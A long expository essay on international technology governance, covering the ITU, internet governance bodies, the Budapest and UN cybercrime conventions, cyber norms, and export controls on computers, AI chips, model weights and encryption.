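The ITU's members set its priorities every four years at a plenipotentiary conference, most recently in Doha in November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Set Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that representatives of 179 of the 194 members attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. Some governments had again proposed a larger role for the ITU in running the internet, an issue that had split the members in 2012. The closing announcement did not explain how the members settled the issue, but HeadTopics' *Satelliten-Boom*, summarising a German news report, describes the ITU's new tasks in the internet, AI and cybersecurity as modest.

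On AI, governments agreed to promote secure and interoperable systems, support international standards and help developing countries build skills, as IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports. These priorities continue the ITU's existing work, which its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* groups under solutions, skills and standards. The European Union went to Doha wanting the ITU to keep its AI work within the ITU's mandate. None of the announced priorities would limit who may develop AI or what they may do with it.

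The conference made more concrete decisions about satellites. It promised the Radiocommunication Bureau more money and better tools to work through its backlog of filings, and it adopted its first resolution on lunar exploration. IT-Online's *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (2026) reports that ten countries have already filed for radio frequencies on or around the Moon, and that hundreds of missions may follow in the coming decades.

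Governments have not yet agreed which frequencies those missions will use, Goldstuck writes in *Signpost*. They will consider this at the 2027 radio conference, after engineers have studied which bands lunar systems can share with existing services. About 80 per cent of the conference's agenda concerns satellites and other systems above the ground, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ITU Secretary-General* (2026). Radio astronomers hope the conference will update the rules protecting their telescopes from large satellite constellations.

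## The internet: shared management and cybercrime treaties

The ITU's rules cover the cables and radio links that carry the internet, but the ITU does not manage the internet itself. Private bodies do most of that work, having taken over a network that the US military first funded. Governments advise these bodies and attend their meetings but have no general power to give them orders. States themselves have written two treaties against cybercrime and a list of voluntary norms for how governments should treat one another's computers.

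### Who runs what

Every network on the internet needs numerical addresses that no other network is using, and a name such as example.org has to lead every user to the same place. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, keeps the master list of endings such as .org and .jp. It also hands out blocks of addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on to internet providers. The US government supervised this work under a contract until 2016. Governments advise ICANN's board through a committee, but the board can reject even advice that no government opposed by a 60 per cent vote of its members.

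The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the internet's protocols, the technical rules computers use to exchange data. Anyone may join its mailing lists, and participants speak for themselves, though many work for large technology firms. The chair of each group judges whether it has reached "rough consensus", without a formal vote, and the IETF then publishes the standard free of charge. Adoption is voluntary, but equipment that does not use the common protocols cannot communicate with the rest of the network, which makes this the kind of agreement Stein called self-enforcing.

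The Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting held every year since 2006, discusses internet policy but has no power to decide anything.

Diplomats call this arrangement "multistakeholder", as opposed to "multilateral", which means that governments decide among themselves. The UN's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) repeats a definition from 2005, in which governments, companies and civil society develop shared rules for the internet "in their respective roles". The definition does not specify these roles, which vary in practice. Engineers have the most influence at the IETF and governments at the UN, while at ICANN the companies that sell domain names bargain with trademark owners, user groups and officials.

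ICANN could in theory use its control of the master list as a sanction. In 2022, a few days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine urged ICANN to revoke the .ru domain. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and not to punish anyone.

### The split in Dubai

Some governments wanted more authority over the internet than this arrangement gave them. In December 2012, when the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty, Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments control of internet names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal during the conference.

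The final text was much milder. According to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries*, members promised to "endeavour" to keep networks secure and agreed that they "should endeavour" to limit unsolicited bulk messages. They also added a sentence saying that the treaty did not address the content of communications. American delegates objected that spam is a kind of content, so a rule against it would invite rules on other content. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* attributes the walkout to late wording that would have extended the treaty to the internet.

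The delegates also argued over a line in the preamble recognising states' right of access to international telecommunication services. Countries under American sanctions, such as Cuba and Sudan, had an obvious interest in such a right. Opponents replied that human rights belong to people, not states, but they lost the vote.

According to ITU's *How many countries signed the treaty on the spot in Dubai?*, 89 of the 144 states entitled to sign did so on the spot. In 1988, 112 had done so. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia refused, while China, Indonesia and Singapore signed. DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) counts all 55 states that did not sign as refusals, but that overstates the opposition, because many delegations said they had to consult their governments first.

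The practical damage was small, because states that stayed out of the new treaty remained bound by the 1988 one, which also governs their dealings with states that joined. Although the two sides disagreed sharply about who should make rules for the internet, neither proposed limiting who could have the technology or how powerful it could become.

### The review of December 2025

The UN General Assembly reviewed the arrangement in December 2025, twenty years after the summit that produced the definition of internet governance, and kept it. The outcome document says that governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder", makes the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN body with its own secretariat, and schedules the next review for 2035. Governments adopted the document by consensus, although Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports that several delegations had serious reservations,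 including over sovereignty.

In the document, the General Assembly asks governments to refrain from shutting down the internet, but its resolutions cannot compel them. Internet use rose from just over 15 per cent of the world's population in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025, and most of the document is about getting the rest online. It takes a similar approach to AI, encouraging wider access to open models, training data and computing power.

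### How the Budapest Convention works

In 2000 a former student in Manila released the ILOVEYOU virus, which infected millions of computers around the world. Philippine prosecutors dropped the case because their country had no law against what he had done. In November 2001 the Council of Europe opened a treaty for signature in Budapest to close such gaps, and it came into force in July 2004.

Each party to the Budapest Convention agrees to criminalize the same acts under its own law, including breaking into computers, intercepting private data, damaging data or systems, computer fraud, and distributing images of child sexual abuse. Each party also gives its police certain powers to collect electronic evidence and agrees to use them on behalf of the other parties.

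Suppose criminals in country A lock the computers of a hospital in country B, using a server in country C. B's police call C's contact point, which has to be available at all hours, and C orders the company that owns the server not to delete its records. B then sends a formal request, and C's authorities obtain the records and hand them over. Without the order, the records might be deleted before the formal request arrived.

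The convention does not restrict governments' own operations. Its offences cover only acts done "without right", and according to its official commentary, this does not affect what a government does under lawful authority, including for national security. A government therefore has no duty to prosecute a spy who breaks into a foreign ministry's computers on its orders.

It also places no restrictions on the technology itself, with one partial exception. Parties must punish people who make, sell or possess a program designed mainly for hacking, if they intend someone to use it for a crime. A security firm may use the same program to test a client's network. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar purpose test, but applies it to governments as well.

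The convention had 81 parties in November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). By July 2026 the Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime* listed 82, including the United States, Japan and Brazil but not China, Russia or India. About 85 per cent of states, including many non-members, have drawn on the convention in their own legislation, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. That is good evidence that laws have converged, but it does not show how often police use them or whether they deter anyone. A protocol to speed up the exchange of evidence had 52 signatures but only two ratifications by December 2025.

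### The United Nations convention

Russia never joined the Budapest Convention. It objected in particular to an article that lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, provided that someone with legal authority to disclose the data consents. Russia proposed a UN treaty instead, and the General Assembly voted in 2019 to begin work on one, despite American and European opposition. The Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024.

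The new convention works in much the same way as the old one. La Prensa's *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito* divides the convention's offences into attacks on computers themselves and older crimes that computers make easier, such as fraud and the grooming of children. Like the old one, the new convention has a network of contact points and a procedure for preserving data quickly, and it adds a chapter on helping poorer countries investigate.

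Seventy-one states and the European Union signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the United Nations. The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* listed 79 signatories by mid-July 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records 16 more by 25 September, including India, Indonesia and the Netherlands, for a total of 95. China, Russia, Britain and France have signed, but the United States has not and says it is still reviewing the text.

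Signing does not bind a state to carry out the treaty, which needs 40 ratifications to come into force. By then only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. Qatar also exempted itself from the articles on child abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, calling them incompatible with Islamic law and its national legislation and values. All three countries opted out of the clause that lets another party take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. States often make that reservation to UN treaties, but it means that none of the three could take another to court for ignoring its obligations.

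### Human-rights objections

Critics worry most about the rules on sharing evidence, which apply to any "serious" crime, not just hacking. A crime is serious if it carries a possible prison sentence of four years or more. *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, points out that many countries punish criticism of the government that severely. A government could ask another for a critic's data and require that government to keep the request secret. It could also raise the penalty for a speech offence to four years to qualify for help.

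FIRE cites Malaysia, whose parliament has passed a cybercrime bill since the country signed the convention. The bill sets a penalty of up to seven years in prison for computer-generated content that falsely appears authentic, if the person intended to break another law. The timing doesn't show that the treaty caused the bill, and governments were punishing online speech long before 2024.

The convention contains safeguards. Parties must respect their human-rights obligations, and a state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. But these safeguards rely on the government that receives the request to apply them, so they offer little protection to a dissident whose data is in a country that also jails dissidents.

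The main difference between the two treaties is that the UN treaty would extend cooperation on electronic evidence to many more authoritarian governments. The scope of its evidence rules cannot fully explain the objections to it, because the Budapest Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime, including those punishable by less than four years in prison.

China and Russia already want to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to criminalize intentionally spreading false information using AI, and a broader Russian draft that covers extremism and the criminal use of AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged caution. Anjum and Abdalla argue that the convention's neutral wording can already cover crimes committed with AI, so supporters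 of new offences should first identify a gap. Both proposals concern how people use AI rather than who may develop it.

### Norms for governments

Neither convention deals with hacking by one government against another. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 norms for this in 2015, and the General Assembly asked all states to follow them. A state should not, for example,

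- intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid;
- attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies in other countries;
- knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts online.

The norms are voluntary and do not forbid espionage or the development of cyber weapons, which would in any case be hard to inspect. The norm on infrastructure covers only acts that already violate a state's obligations under international law, so a government can deny both the act and its illegality.

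UN talks on ICT security went through six expert groups and two larger working groups before becoming permanent, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The new body, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia called for legally binding agreements at the session. But Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* states that the Mechanism decides everything by consensus, so any member can block a stricter commitment. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the norms.

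The evidence on compliance is mostly discouraging. In December 2015, months after the experts agreed on the norms, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya, a 2017 attack that the White House said caused $10 billion of damage worldwide. In 2019, American officials told reporters that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid. In 2024, the United States and its allies accused Chinese state hackers of gaining access to American energy and water systems in order to disrupt them in a crisis. Russia and China deny the accusations. Known attacks are also an incomplete sample, since nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against.

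The best evidence of restraint comes from a separate agreement in September 2015, in which China and the United States promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking for their own companies' benefit. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in 2014, after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The threat of charges and sanctions may have achieved more than the agreement.

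### Whether anyone is restrained

Perry World House argues that controls on information technology have been weak because the harms are hard to see and leaders are reluctant to give up a national advantage. The second reason fits the internet well. Governments have kept the right to spy and to build cyber weapons, and they have not reliably honoured their promises not to use those weapons against power grids.

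The Budapest Convention is a binding use restriction that forbids harmful uses of computers, but it falls on private people. A government usually gives up little by jailing thieves, and in return it gets help catching those who rob its own citizens. It has less reason to jail hackers who attack only foreigners or sometimes work for its intelligence services. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, and many ransomware gangs have operated from Russia. The UN convention would require a state that refuses to extradite a citizen because of his nationality to consider prosecuting him at home, but a government that wants to protect a hacker can find the evidence insufficient.

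Technical bodies have sometimes constrained governments more effectively than diplomats have. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American and British surveillance in 2013, the IETF declared that mass monitoring was an attack on the network and that engineers should design protocols to resist it. Encryption has since spread, making it harder for intelligence agencies to read traffic in bulk, though they can still break into particular devices or demand data from companies. This restrains states, but it is not international control because they never agreed to it.

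## Computers, chips and satellite navigation: from military control to open markets

The US armed forces funded, or were the first to buy, several general-purpose technologies that companies later took over, including computers, integrated circuits (chips that hold many transistors), satellite navigation and the internet. American officials mostly allowed this within the United States because a large civilian industry gave them better and cheaper equipment. Governments have tried harder to keep such technologies from foreign rivals. Britain once banned the export of textile machines, for example, and the United States has restricted exports of AI chips.

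### From only customer to minor customer

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. Its managers feared that the military would classify the device, so they told the armed forces about it only a week before the public announcement, according to Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*. The armed forces did not ask for secrecy. They later paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a Bell Labs symposium on transistors, according to Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*. They also wanted knowledge of computers to spread, apparently because they expected to need a large industry to draw on.

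Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit in 1958, largely with its own money but with military orders in mind. Two government programmes then created a market. The guidance computers for NASA's Apollo spacecraft used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, and by 1965 the Minuteman II nuclear missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer. Mowery gives the government's share of American sales, which includes civilian agencies such as NASA:

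| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% |
| 1965 | 79 | 55% |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% |

Slomovic puts the 1965 share at 72 per cent of the same total, so it is unclear how fast the share fell in the mid-1960s. Government spending on these chips grew from $4 million in 1962 to about $241 million in 1974, then fell to about $208 million in 1978. Civilian demand grew much faster and kept growing.

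The cost of making early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time total output doubled. At 25 per cent, five doublings would cut the cost to about 24 per cent of its starting level. Military orders supported the first doublings, at prices few companies would accept. Once chips were cheap enough for computer makers and then for consumer goods, civilian sales supported the later doublings and funded most of the research, and the armed forces could buy from this civilian-funded market.

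By the 1970s military chips often lagged behind commercial ones in performance. The armed forces wanted parts that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and suppliers had to keep making them for the whole life of a weapon. To catch up, the Defense Department ran a programme to develop very fast circuits, which Mowery says cost nearly $900 million over ten years and failed to meet its objectives. Intel refused to take part, and Slomovic reports that some firms stayed out partly because security rules might have kept them from selling the results commercially. The department could no longer offer firms enough business to make them accept such rules.

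### ARPANET and GPS

The Defense Department's research agency opened ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in 1969 to connect computers at universities and research centres. In 1983 the department moved its operational traffic to a separate network. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, then built a faster network for universities, and ARPANET closed in 1990. The foundation barred most commercial traffic from its main lines, so companies built their own and connected them to one another. Congress loosened the restriction in 1992, and in April 1995 the foundation shut down its main lines and left the traffic to private carriers.

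The Global Positioning System (GPS) opened to civilians differently, because the US military still owns and runs the satellites. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. President Ronald Reagan responded by offering GPS to civil aviation free of charge once the system was ready. GPS already had a less precise signal for civilians, which the military later deliberately degraded, so civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres.

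This policy, called selective availability, became hard to sustain. During the Gulf War of 1990–91 the US military did not have enough military receivers, so it bought thousands of civilian ones and switched off the deliberate error for its own troops. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections that removed most of the error for ships near the coast. President Bill Clinton ended selective availability in May 2000, and civilian receivers became accurate to within about 20 metres. The military kept a more secure signal and worked on ways to jam the civilian one in a war zone.

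### Britain's bans on exporting machines and skill

Britain was the first industrial country to try to keep its machines from competitors. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists statutes from the 1690s onwards, which covered textile machines and later tools for the metal trades. Other laws punished people who recruited skilled workers to go abroad. These laws are the longest historical test of whether a leading country can deny others a general-purpose technology, though they were not international control because Britain acted alone.

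A parliamentary committee reported in 1824 that stopping determined artisans from leaving was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" (Hansard). Parliament lifted the restrictions on emigration that year but kept the ban on exporting many machines. In 1826 one member of Parliament complained that British makers could not fill an order for £20,000 of machinery, while skilled workers went abroad to build the same machines (Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*).

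William Gladstone, then the minister for trade, persuaded Parliament to lift the ban on exporting machines in 1843. In his speech, recorded in Hansard, he described how smugglers shipped machines in pieces. Customs officers could usually seize only some of the parts. These were worthless without the rest, so the owners bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them.

According to Gladstone, foreign manufacturers had once paid 50 per cent more than British ones for machinery because they depended on smugglers. After Belgium developed its own machine industry, the difference fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. Belgian machine exports averaged £146,000 a year over the five years before his speech, and he blamed the ban for this competition. But emigration had also helped Belgium's industry. William Cockerill, an English mechanic, had started building textile machines there around 1799,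 and his family's business became one of the largest in Europe.

Gladstone was arguing for repeal and took much of his evidence from British machine makers who wanted to export, but he conceded that the ban had seemed to protect Britain's monopoly for some time. He also reported that makers of cotton machinery in Zurich had given up after Britain relaxed its rules on those machines, because they could not compete with Lancashire. This suggests that the ban had sheltered foreign machine makers as well as British textile mills.

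### CoCom and the rising limits on computers

The Western allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from communist countries. It had no treaty or means of enforcement, and each member applied the agreed list through its own laws. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, counts 86 embargoed items in 1949, 285 during the Korean War and 149 in 1976. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which needed unanimous approval. The annual value of exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers were among the items most often involved.

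CoCom began controlling computers in 1958, but its members also competed to sell them. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) describes how the United States refused in 1975 to let the American firm Burroughs sell China a large computer. France wanted to sell China a similar machine, made by another American company, for oil exploration. Washington approved the French sale in October 1976, after China agreed to let a technician work at the site for eighteen months. According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States compromised with Britain by letting British firms sell slower computers to the East while restricting faster ones.

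By the 1990s officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. An exporter needed a licence for any computer above the limit for its destination. In September 1993 the United States raised its general limit from 12.5 to 194 MTOPS and proposed that CoCom adopt 500, as HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reported. CoCom closed in 1994 because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict, and the Wassenaar Arrangement that followed gave them no veto over one another's sales. The United States kept its own limits. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, give the following figures for China and Russia:

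| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for others |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for others |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limits rose mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching them. A new desktop computer in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules. The National Academies' *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) had warned that the most advanced computing became mainstream within a few years. Users could also link many small machines to do the work of a large one, which a limit on each machine did not prevent.

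Some buyers evaded the rules. In the 1990s a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers (17 according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office) without a licence. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre.

Whether CoCom succeeded is still disputed. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", and McLoughlin and Fergusson point to the poor state of Soviet technology when the bloc collapsed. The Central Intelligence Agency estimated in 1975 that Chinese computers were about ten years behind American ones. But central planning had held back Soviet industry, and the Cultural Revolution had disrupted Chinese science, so CoCom was not responsible for the whole gap.

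### American chip controls since 2022

The chip controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022 were also based on performance. Officials score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The 2022 rules restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. They also restricted chipmaking machines and barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important machines, added their own restrictions in 2023, bringing the policy closer to CoCom's joint denial.

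Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with a version for China that was as fast at arithmetic but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted that version too by dropping the data-exchange test, and it also restricted some slower chips that had high performance for their size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had fast memory, making it useful for running finished models. In December 2024 the department restricted the memory itself.

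US policy on AI chip exports changed several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration announced licensing rules that covered most of the world. In April the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which led Nvidia to take a charge of about $4.5 billion. In May it cancelled the Biden rules, just before most of them were due to apply. In July it reversed its decision on the H20 and then asked for 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip.

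China also used export controls. In October 2025 it announced broad restrictions on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, at the end of that month, China suspended those restrictions for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklists to thousands of subsidiaries.

In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing case-by-case review of licences for chips scoring below 21,000, subject to a volume cap and independent testing in the United States. The score at which it presumed refusal had therefore risen more than fourfold in just over three years. Under CoCom and its successor rules, limits mostly rose because controlled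 computers had become commonplace. The H200 was still scarce and valuable, though Nvidia had newer chips, so bargaining over trade and revenue probably explains more of this increase than wider availability does.

The controls have made advanced chips harder to obtain in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Yet DeepSeek released models in late 2024 and early 2025 that came close to the best American ones. It trained them on Nvidia chips designed to comply with the 2022 rules, so its success is better evidence of gaps in those rules than in the stricter ones that followed. Smuggling also weakened the controls. CNAS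 estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, a range too wide to establish precisely how much the controls reduced supply.

### Models and data on a control list

Export officials find AI models harder to classify than chips. Most control lists describe a physical item and add the software and technical information connected with it. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that software is usually controlled only if it is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. Technical information must be "required" for the item to reach the performance that the list controls.

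A model trained on labelled images to guide a particular missile would probably meet these tests. A general language model that the missile's designers also use would probably not, because its makers built it for everyone. Basic learning algorithms are even less likely to qualify. Training data can be easier to judge, because how engineers select and label it often reveals its purpose.

Public software and information are generally exempt from export controls, so a company can put a model beyond most controls by publishing it. Governments can still require a licence for a model that isn't on a control list if the exporter is sending it to a weapons programme, but they have to find out about the transfer. Models cross borders as files, and SIPRI notes that officials may need digital forensics to prove that anyone sent one.

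The Biden administration's rules of January 2025, since cancelled, would instead have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the models were for. This would have avoided arguments about purpose, but the limit would have had the same weakness as MTOPS. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations.

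### Whether delay is failure

Critics of supply denial say that it only shifts sales to other suppliers. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* argues that refusing licences for products available elsewhere costs American firms the sale without keeping the products out of circulation. The argument is strong for ordinary computers in the 1990s but weaker for today's best AI chips, because few companies can make them and nearly all depend on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

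The other common objection, that the target will eventually catch up, counts against a policy only if the policy was meant to be permanent. Britain's early laws aimed to keep whole crafts at home and failed to do so. CoCom's members expected technology to spread and tried to preserve a lead. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that in some technologies staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and the United States should keep as large a lead as possible.

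The same delay matters more when a technology is improving quickly. If the best chips double in speed every two years, a country four years behind has chips a quarter as fast as the best, compared with about three-quarters as fast if they double every ten years. But rapid improvement makes a fixed export limit out of date sooner, so officials have to choose between raising it and restricting goods that have become ordinary.

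Denying a country a technology can also guarantee customers for its own industry, which shortens the resulting delay. China already wanted self-sufficiency and was subsidising chipmakers before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. Nvidia argues that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. There is a precedent in the Zurich machine makers, who gave up when British machines became available. But Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip, while nobody in Zurich was discouraging mills from buying British machines.

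## Cryptography: export controls and their relaxation in the 1990s

Governments have also tried to restrict exports of software, which can leave a country as a file or a printed book. Their longest attempt concerned encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most uses of computers and the internet now depend on encryption, though economists do not list it as a general-purpose technology in its own right. During the 1990s the United States went from treating nearly all encryption as a weapon to letting companies sell it almost anywhere.

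### Why encryption counted as a munition

For decades after the Second World War, governments and their armed forces bought almost all encryption equipment. The United States therefore kept it on the Munitions List, which the State Department administered with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. CoCom, the Western export-control group, also listed it as a munition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001). A munitions licence covered a named product and customer and could take months to obtain. Officials could refuse it even if the customer could easily buy the same product elsewhere.

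Civilian demand for cryptography grew as computers began to exchange money and records. A bank clerk can recognise a colleague's voice on the telephone, but a computer needs cryptography to check that a payment order is genuine. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had developed, for its sensitive but unclassified data. In the same decade academics invented public-key cryptography, on which online shopping later depended. It lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over an open line.

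The NSA first hoped for legal power over cryptographic research, but a committee set up to study the problem recommended only that authors voluntarily show the agency their papers. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that export rules proved more effective. No American law restricted the use of encryption at home. But a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so the export rules also weakened the encryption Americans could buy.

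Officials tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength. Diffie and Landau object that a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough to protect a top-secret message.

### Key lengths and the machine of 1998

The usual measure of an encryption method's strength was the length of its key in bits, or binary digits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number. If the method has no flaw, an attacker has to try keys one by one and will on average find the right one after trying half of them.

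In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, demonstrated a purpose-built machine that, according to EFF, tested 88 billion keys a second. The last column of the table applies that speed to other key lengths.

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.7 days |
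| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 220,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

In a public contest the machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. This was somewhat lucky, because at its speed the machine had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys.

The group had built the machine in under a year for less than $250,000. The group had not found a flaw in the DES algorithm, and cryptographers had said for years that its 56-bit keys were too short. But *The Current State of DES* (1998), in Dr. Dobb's Journal, noted that the US government had long denied that such machines were possible. If a charity could afford one, so could any intelligence service and many criminals. John Gilmore, who led the project, predicted that within five years a teenager might build one for a school science fair, according to O'Reilly, the publisher of a book about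 the machine.

The same arithmetic shows why no compromise on key length could last. Moving from 56 to 128 bits adds almost nothing to the user's work but multiplies the attacker's by about 5 × 10²¹. Even a billion of these machines would need some 60 billion years to find a 128-bit key. A limit low enough to help the NSA left customers exposed to anyone with a modest budget, and computers became cheaper every year.

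### From 40 bits to any length

The first relaxation came in 1992, when the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer could break such a key in about a month. They argue that the NSA still had reason to dislike the deal, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to sort messages worth recording from the rest. This sorting would have become much harder if a few per cent of the world's messages had used even weak encryption.

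In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper, which offered strong encryption with a way in for the government. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip contained an 80-bit encryption method and its own permanent key.
2. Two federal agencies each held half of that permanent key.
3. At the start of a call, the chip sent out the temporary key for that call, encrypted under the permanent key.
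4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves, rebuild the permanent key and decrypt the call.

The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but few people bought it. Foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys the American government held. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the strong encryption while forging the data the police would rely on to decrypt it.

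The administration then offered export permission in exchange for access to encryption keys. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's controls, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put this into effect on 30 December. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for arrangements like Clipper's that let someone else obtain the key. The transfer relaxed controls less than it appeared to, because the Justice Department gained a vote on policy and officials still did not have to consider whether foreign firms sold equivalent products.

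In September 1998, two months after the EFF's demonstration, the administration dropped the promise and allowed 56-bit exports to most countries, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. A year later Vice-President Al Gore announced that key length would largely cease to matter, and the new rules came out on 14 January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to businesses and individuals everywhere except in seven countries that the US government accused of sponsoring terrorism. They first had to submit the product for a technical review, and could ship it if they heard nothing within 30 days. They could also sell foreign governments "retail" products, meaning widely sold ones that they did not customise. Equipment for protecting a national communications network did not qualify as retail.

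### Bernstein and source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence, so he sued. In 1996 a federal district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech under the First Amendment. It then struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

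The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling two to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The rules let officials refuse a licence on grounds as broad as national security, set no firm deadlines, and gave applicants no way to go before a judge. The dissenting judge argued that most people use source code to make a computer do something, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

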